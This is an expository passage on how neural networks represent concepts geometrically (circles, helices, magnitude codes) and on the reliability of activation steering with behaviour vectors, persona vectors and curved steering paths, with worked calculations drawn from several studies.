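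For example, suppose the target dot product is 3 for a day of the week with itself, 2 for neighbouring days, 1 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. Because shifting every day by one leaves the 7 × 7 table of dot products unchanged, its eigenvectors, the independent patterns that compose it, are cosines and sines around the cycle. One pattern is constant and only moves all the days together. The slowest cosine and sine account for 84% of the remaining variation. A model with few dimensions keeps the strongest patterns, and this pair places the days on a circle.

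Historical years have no such cycle and form a smooth open curve instead. Karkada and colleagues' predictions also matched the geometry of large language models, although their proof covers only word embeddings. The geometry persisted at moderate embedding dimensions even when they removed every sentence that named two months. They attribute this to an underlying variable that also affects other words. For months, this variable could be the season, since January and February both occur near words for winter.

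*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. For months, the theory predicts circles and saddle shapes, and for objects in the night sky, it predicts a spherical arrangement that also occurs in language models. Nava and Wyart use related reasoning for hierarchies, where the symmetry comes from exchanging similar branches of a tree.

Symmetry alone does not produce a parallelogram. Suppose the dot products of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" depend only on whether gender and language match. Let s be the value when both match, s_g when only gender differs, s_l when only language differs, and s_gl when both differ. Then

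‖king − queen − roi + reine‖² = 4(s − s_g − s_l + s_gl).

With values of 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the right-hand side is zero and the words form a parallelogram. If the last value is 0.2, the symmetry still holds exactly, but the affine relation fails. For that relation to hold, the co-occurrence statistics must therefore also lack an interaction between gender and language.

### Storing order by magnitude

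A network can also store several values along the same directions and distinguish them by size, as decimal numbers do with digits. The number 352 equals 300 + 50 + 2, and adding 30 changes its middle digit from 5 to 8. But no threshold separates numbers whose middle digit is 5 from those whose middle digit is 8, because 180 lies between 150 and 250.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar code in gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order, so the state vector at the end of the input had to hold the whole sequence.

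Csordás and colleagues first tested whether each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace. They chose a target sequence and built two others, each matching the target in some positions and filled with random tokens elsewhere. Together, the two contained every token of the target. A learnt rotation assigned coordinates of the state vector to positions. If the subspaces existed, copying the right coordinates from one state to the other would make the network output the target. A second test looked for subspaces that stored pairs of neighbouring tokens.

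Neither test explained the smallest networks. Their gates closed gradually as the sequence progressed, which suggested that each token's vector was multiplied by a factor that depended on its position. In simplified form, the state is

h = r₁E(token 1) + r₂E(token 2) + … + r_L E(token L),

where E gives a vector for each token and r_j is the scale for position j. To replace token A with token B at position j, the third intervention added r_j[E(B) − E(A)], with learnt vectors and scales. The table gives the share of correct outputs by the size of the state vector:

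| | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each token pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled token vectors | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

To check whether the search for subspaces simply fails in small networks, Csordás and colleagues applied it to small control networks that did not receive their own previous outputs, and it succeeded. Thirty symbols fit on a circle, so nine positions could in principle use nine separate planes, or 18 dimensions. Training evidently did not find such a solution even with 48 or 64 dimensions, so lack of room does not fully explain the magnitude code.

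Csordás and colleagues present the code as a counterexample to the strong version of the linear hypothesis. It also conflicts with the measurement version, since large contributions from some positions can hide smaller ones from a linear probe. But the simplified formula is exactly additive, because each token at each position contributes a fixed vector, so replacing one token with another at a given position always adds the same shift. The layer with red circles at 0, red squares at 1, blue circles at 10 and blue squares at 11 is a two-position code of this kind. The four-point example has the opposite problem, since the probes work but the shifts differ.

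### Whether a curve counts as linear

Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in one sense, because each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Their revised hypothesis describes an activation as

z = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … ,

where each f_i may have several coordinates and the matrices V_i place different features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Only a few features are active at a time. This keeps the sum on which superposition relies and gives up only the requirement that every feature be one-dimensional. Csordás and colleagues report that Olah made a similar argument in 2024, that representing features as directions matters more to the hypothesis than having one dimension for each. The reply works for circles and helices, but it does not cover the magnitude code, in which all positions share the same subspace.

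However, knowing that the means lie in a subspace only loosely constrains their positions. The means for seven days always fit in a six-dimensional subspace, whatever the network has learnt. The claim that they lie in a plane is stronger, because it requires them to satisfy four independent affine relations, but it does not determine the coefficients of those relations. The days could lie in order around a circle, in order along a line, or in no order. These arrangements differ in the mean step to the next day and in which groups of days a linear probe can separate.

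In the addition experiments, projecting an activation onto the nine main directions preserves much of its effect, but computing the projection requires the activation itself. The helix is a more specific description, and it gives the activation from the number alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the results did not change meaningfully when they fitted and tested the helix on separate numbers, so the formula also predicts activations for numbers outside the fit.

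## Behaviour vectors and control of output

In the addition experiments, researchers replaced an activation with one calculated for a particular number. Steering with a behaviour vector is simpler because it adds the same vector to every activation. It therefore relies on one shift changing the behaviour in every context, which is the assumption behind additive structure.

### Computing and adding the vector

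A widely used method, contrastive activation addition, computes the vector from multiple-choice questions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with a preference for immediate rewards. One question offers 100 dollars after a week as option A and 10 dollars right away as option B. The model reads the question twice, once with "B" filled in as the answer and once with "A". At a chosen layer, the researcher records both activations at the answer letter and subtracts the second from the first. The average over n questions is the behaviour vector:

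s = (1/n) Σ [z(question i, matching answer) − z(question i, other answer)].

The steering vector s is the difference between the two class means, not the weights of the best probe. Answers that match the behaviour are labelled A as often as B, so the effect of the letters cancels in the average. To steer the model, the researcher adds λs to the activations at the same layer while the model answers new questions. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the steering.

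The usual measure of success is the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other answer. If h(z) is this difference as a function of the activation z, then for small λ

h(z + λs) ≈ h(z) + λ s·∇h(z),

where ∇h is the gradient of h. At the last layer, as in the LLaMA-2 test, the gradient is the same for every text. From a middle layer onwards the computation is nonlinear, so the gradient depends on the input, and the same vector can help on one question and hurt on another.

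A consistent change in the output would show that later layers use the direction, at least at the tested layer and for the tested inputs and strengths. It would not show that the model relies on this direction when nobody intervenes. Large values of λ can also produce activations unlike any that ordinary text produces, so success at moderate values is little evidence that large values will work.

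### Effects that differ between inputs

Early studies mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined effects on individual questions. It tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets, mostly about personality traits and opinions. Its measure, steerability, is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logit differences at seven values of the multiplier λ between −1.5 and 1.5. Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which means the vector made the intended answer less likely.

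Part of this variation depended on which letter, or which of "Yes" and "No", stood for the intended answer, even though the training data were balanced. Suppose, for example, that adding the vector raises the logit difference by p through the behaviour itself, but also shifts the model towards answering "B" by q. The effect is then p + q when B is the intended answer and p − q when A is. With p = 1 and q = 2, the effects are 3 and −1, so the average is positive although steering fails on half of the questions. Balancing the training data removes the letter from the vector but does not control how later layers respond to the vector. Much of the variation in other datasets remained unexplained.

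Tan and colleagues also applied the vectors to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked on these, though less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This limits the vectors' usefulness, because people often want to steer a model towards something it would not normally do.

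Braun examined why some behaviours are easier to steer, using 36 of these datasets and layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, 250 questions supplied the vector and 500 others tested it. About a third of all test answers moved the wrong way, with a range from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the training activations predicted success. The first was agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean. The second was separation along the behaviour vector, measured by

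d′ = (distance between the means) / (standard deviation within the classes),

with the activations projected onto the line through the two means. Datasets with more agreement or a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

When the individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, which shortens their mean, the behaviour vector. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the behaviour vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the vector would be 1 divided by this ratio, and the average cosine between two differences would be the square of that value. Ratios of 2 and 4 would then correspond to typical angles of about 76° and 86° between two differences, so the differences are far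 from parallel even in the most steerable datasets.

Braun added each vector at its original length, so the same λ moved activations less for behaviours with low agreement, whose vectors were shorter. This alone would reduce the average effect. It would not explain why a larger share of answers moved the wrong way, because for small steps the length of the vector does not affect the sign of the change.

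Different training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and some with five worked examples. Vectors from different formats for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no format was consistently better, and datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever format was used. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a preprint with the same findings, also reports that 29% to 43% of answers moved the wrong way, depending on the format.

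Adding instructions and examples to the prompt made the differences from individual pairs agree more. This is probably because an instruction adds the same text to every pair and so contributes the same difference each time, whether or not that difference helps steer the behaviour. High agreement is therefore a useful sign of reliable steering when comparing behaviours with one prompt format, but changing the prompt to increase agreement does not make steering more reliable.

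Braun also separated the classes using directions from two standard linear classifiers. For a behaviour that was hard to steer, the classes overlapped along the behaviour vector but barely along the classifier directions. This resembles the earlier cases in which separable classes lack a consistent shift. However, Braun fitted and evaluated the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 dimensions. With fewer activations than dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate the classes however the activations are labelled.

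### Why size and separation can disagree

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no link between separation and steering success. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of famous people. They computed each vector from 200 examples at layer 15, and another language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and average score was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero.

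The paper describes its measure of separation in one place as the difference between mean activations and in another as the difference between the scores of the positive and negative examples. Neither version accounts for the spread within each class. For example, the means for formal and informal style might be 6 units apart with a standard deviation of 6 along that line, while those for positive and negative sentiment are 2 units apart with a standard deviation of 0.5. Style has the longer vector, but its d′ (the distance between the means divided by the standard deviation) is only 1, compared with 4 for sentiment. If the projections are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies 31% of the style examples and 2% of the sentiment examples.

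Sampling noise can also lengthen a vector while making its direction worse. Let d be the true difference between the class means, and V the sum of the variances of both classes over all dimensions. With n independent examples per class, the estimated vector has an expected squared length of

‖d‖² + V/n.

For ‖d‖ = 1 and V = 30, ten examples per class give a vector of length about 2 whose cosine with the true direction is about 0.5. With 300 examples, the length falls to 1.05 and the cosine rises to 0.95. This matches Bas and Novak's further finding that, as they used more examples, the measured differences shrank but steering improved and tolerated higher strengths.

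A third reason is that longer vectors reach harmful strengths at smaller steering coefficients. As the coefficient rose in the same experiments, the intended behaviour first increased and then declined, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. At a given coefficient, a long vector may be past the point where the behaviour peaks while a shorter one is still near it. Averaged over all trials, the steered answers scored 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers to prompts that described the behaviour.

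Steering's performance also depended on the kind of behaviour. It scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model, but 51.4 on imitating famous people, where prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. They tested only one layer, which may explain some of the failures.

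The two studies also differ in their models and tasks. Braun measured the choice between two given answers, and Bas and Novak scored free text. Their results therefore do not isolate the effect of standardisation, but a later study used standardised measures on a wider range of models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* covers 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Its main measure is the signal-to-noise ratio

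SNR = ‖s‖² / V,

with V estimated from the training activations. The study compared this ratio with Braun's agreement measure and two others. Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are enough to separate the two classes, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the individual differences occupy.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Rank correlation with recovery of a known direction |
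|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.42 |

The correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability stayed at 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Vector length may explain part of this correlation, because a longer vector has a higher ratio and also moves activations further per unit of λ. Length is unlikely to explain all of it, since agreement does not depend directly on length and predicted steerability almost as well.

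The last column comes from artificial activations built as sums of many feature vectors, as in superposition, with one known direction for the behaviour. The noise formula helps to explain its high values. If the true signal-to-noise ratio is R = ‖d‖²/V, the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is approximately

1 / √(1 + 1/(nR)).

With 100 examples per class, a ratio of 0.01 gives a cosine of 0.71 and a ratio of 0.1 gives 0.95. The ratio was almost unrelated to the overlap between features and only weakly related to the number of active features. A high ratio thus suggests that a vector has recovered a stable direction, but the results from real models are correlations. Another factor that always accompanies the behaviour in the examples could also produce a high ratio.

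### Sums and overlaps

If behaviours combine additively, it should be possible to add their vectors. Researchers have tried this with task vectors. Hendel and co-workers (2023) inserted one in place of the activation for a new question, which was enough to make the model carry out the task. Todd and co-workers (2024) built similar "function vectors" from the average outputs of selected attention heads and added them to the activations of new prompts. They also combined vectors for tasks on lists of countries, where the model must return the first or the last item, either copied or replaced by its capital. The combination is

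v(last, capital) ≈ v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) − v(first, copy).

This is the same parallelogram relation as for the coloured shapes, with position and operation as the two concepts. The last term is necessary because each function vector is an average output rather than a difference, so adding the first two would count their common part twice. Todd and co-workers found that such combinations worked to some extent. This agrees with Zhou's results for facts in a prompt, where adding two separate shifts worked less often than using the joint shift.

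A behaviour vector is a difference between mean activations, so two vectors that subtract the same baseline can overlap because of it. Suppose the mean activations for cheerful, formal and neutral answers are at right angles and equally long. The vectors "cheerful minus neutral" and "formal minus neutral" then have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the neutral mean. A positive cosine between two behaviour vectors therefore does not show that the behaviours are related. Comparing each behaviour with its own opposite, or with a separate sample of neutral text if noise is the concern, helps to identify overlap that comes from the baseline.

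Persona vectors, which Chen and co-workers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, represent character traits. Each vector is the difference between the model's mean activations over its answers to prompts that ask for a trait and over its answers to prompts that ask for the opposite. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used such vectors to test whether steering one behaviour can bring out another.

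Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictitious character that loves owls and acacia trees. The model did not adopt either preference from the documents alone. When prompted to prefer owls, it also named the acacia as its favourite tree in 56% of answers. The researchers then generated 500 answers that favoured owls and 500 that favoured a different animal or declined to choose, discarded those that did not follow the prompt, and computed a vector for the owl preference from the rest. Adding this vector produced the acacia preference in up to 60% of answers. The same method produced no acacia preference in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

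The owl vector might have contained some of the acacia vector. To test this, Hahm and colleagues removed the shared component. With s₁ for the owl vector and s₂ for the acacia vector, they used

s₁ − [(s₁·s₂) / ‖s₂‖²] s₂,

which is perpendicular to s₂. The model still named acacias in up to 70% of answers. In two other pairs of behaviours, the highest rates were 90% and 70% before the removal and 80% and 60% after it. These are the best results over many layers and strengths, and each behaviour had only ten test questions, so a difference of ten points may come from a single answer.

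The experiment shows that overlap between the two extracted vectors can't fully explain the link, but the link could still be linear. In the earlier example of noisy classes, the difference of means was (2, 3) and the best probe had the weights (2, 1/3). The vector (3, −2) is perpendicular to the difference of means and equally long, yet adding it changes the probe's reading by 5.33, compared with 5 for (2, 3). If later layers read the acacia preference with such weights, removing s₂ from s₁ would not stop the owl vector from affecting it. Later layers could also have learnt from the documents to derive one preference from the other.

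### Affine steering and the reference point

Adding a behaviour vector moves every activation by the same amount, including those that already show the behaviour. Suppose that, along the direction for formality, informal texts average 10 and formal texts average 14. Adding the difference of 4 moves a typical informal text to 14, but also moves a typical formal text from 14 to 18, beyond the usual range. Setting the coordinate to 14 for every text avoids this but removes all variation in formality.

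The reference point matters most when researchers want to remove a property. Subtracting an activation's whole component along the style direction sets the coordinate to 0. In this example, a neutral value would be 12, and 0 is 10 units below the average informal text. The affine alternative subtracts only the deviation from 12, which leaves the coordinate at 12. Adding a fixed vector computed as a difference of means does not raise this problem, because the difference does not depend on the origin.

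Singh and co-workers (2024) studied steering maps of the form Wz + b and derived the ones that change activations least, on average, while matching a target class. If only the means have to match, the answer is the familiar constant shift,

z′ = z + m₁ − m₀,

where m₀ is the mean of the source class and m₁ that of the target. A behaviour vector with λ = 1 is therefore already the best map of this kind, provided it acts only on the source class. After the shift, the classes have equal means, which is the condition in the erasure theorem of Belrose and co-workers.

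The second version also matches the covariance matrices, Σ₀ and Σ₁:

z′ = m₁ + A(z − m₀), with A Σ₀ Aᵀ = Σ₁.

In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. If informal texts have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and formal texts have a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2, an informal text at 11 moves to 14 + 2·(11 − 10) = 16, while the constant shift would move it to 15. In more dimensions, many matrices A satisfy the condition, and requiring the least change selects one.

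Under such a map, the change from z to z′ depends on z, so the differences can point in different directions even though one formula describes them all. Braun suggests that low agreement among the differences may mean that a behaviour is represented nonlinearly, but an affine map could also produce it. The rotation that takes each weekday to the next is an extreme case, since its steps sum to zero over a full week.

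The additional flexibility makes the map harder to estimate. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 250 examples has no variance in most directions. In practice, researchers therefore have to restrict the map to a few directions or simplify the matrices. Matching means and covariances also does not guarantee that each text's activation moves to where it would have been in the other style, because the same two sets of activations are compatible with different pairings of individual texts.

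### Curved paths

When the values of a concept lie on a curve, a method can follow the curve instead of adding a fixed vector. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes such a method for models that generate images from text. An encoder e estimates an activation's position on a learnt curve γ, and steering by α adds

γ(e(z) + α) − γ(e(z)).

If the curve is a straight line, γ(t) = c + tw, the added vector is αw for every activation. Otherwise, the added vector depends on the starting position.

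Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths through the activation space of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, the researchers averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They moved activations from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

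Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the neighbouring values in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it tended to jump between distant values, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. This is because the straight path leaves the region where the model's activations for actual days lie. On a weekday circle with a radius of 1, for example, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre.

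To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary answer probabilities and added up the distance from it along each path:

| Concept | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight paths were 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs. The researchers then reversed the test and searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers. The paths they found lay closer to the activation curve than straight lines did, although the match for ages was only moderate (R² of 0.47, against 0.24 for straight lines).

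A full step in a straight line still reaches the intended value, so the shape of the path matters mainly for partial changes. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tests a partial change in a language model that infers a normal distribution from the text. The aim was to move the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Adding part of a difference-of-means vector towards activations for a mean of 700 moved the mean to 500 but made the predicted distribution much too wide. Following a curve fitted to the activations kept the standard deviation close to 100.

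These curves require labelled values in a known order, which few behaviours have. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as finding the shortest path under a rule for measuring distance. The path is straight under ordinary distance, but it bends to stay within the region of typical activations if the rule makes distances longer outside it. The method learns this rule without labelled averages or a prescribed order. On four arithmetic tasks, it reliably produced the target answer, but its paths were more natural than other methods' only when there were few possible answers.

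*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only two classes to steer traits such as enthusiasm. The method describes activations with a few combinations of polynomial terms, adds a fixed vector in that description, and finds an activation that approximately matches the result. It restores unchanged whatever the description leaves out. Because the description is nonlinear, a straight step in it corresponds to a curved path in the latent space. The paper reports consistent improvements over linear steering in two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

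Raval and colleagues attribute the improvements to curvature. To measure it, they divide the length of the shortest path between two points through a learnt model of the activations by the straight-line distance between those points in the model's coordinates. They take a ratio above 1 to indicate a curved space. However, a model that produces activations by multiplying all its coordinates by 3 gives a ratio of 3 without any curvature. High ratios alone therefore do not show that a trait lies on a curve unless the two distances are on the same scale.

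The artificial data provide a clearer test because the two classes lie on spheres of known size. The curved method had its largest advantage on the smallest spheres, which have the strongest curvature. But the linear steps were up to 20 units long, while the smallest sphere had a radius of 0.5. A straight step of that length ends far from the sphere in any direction, so part of the advantage may come from the choice of step length.
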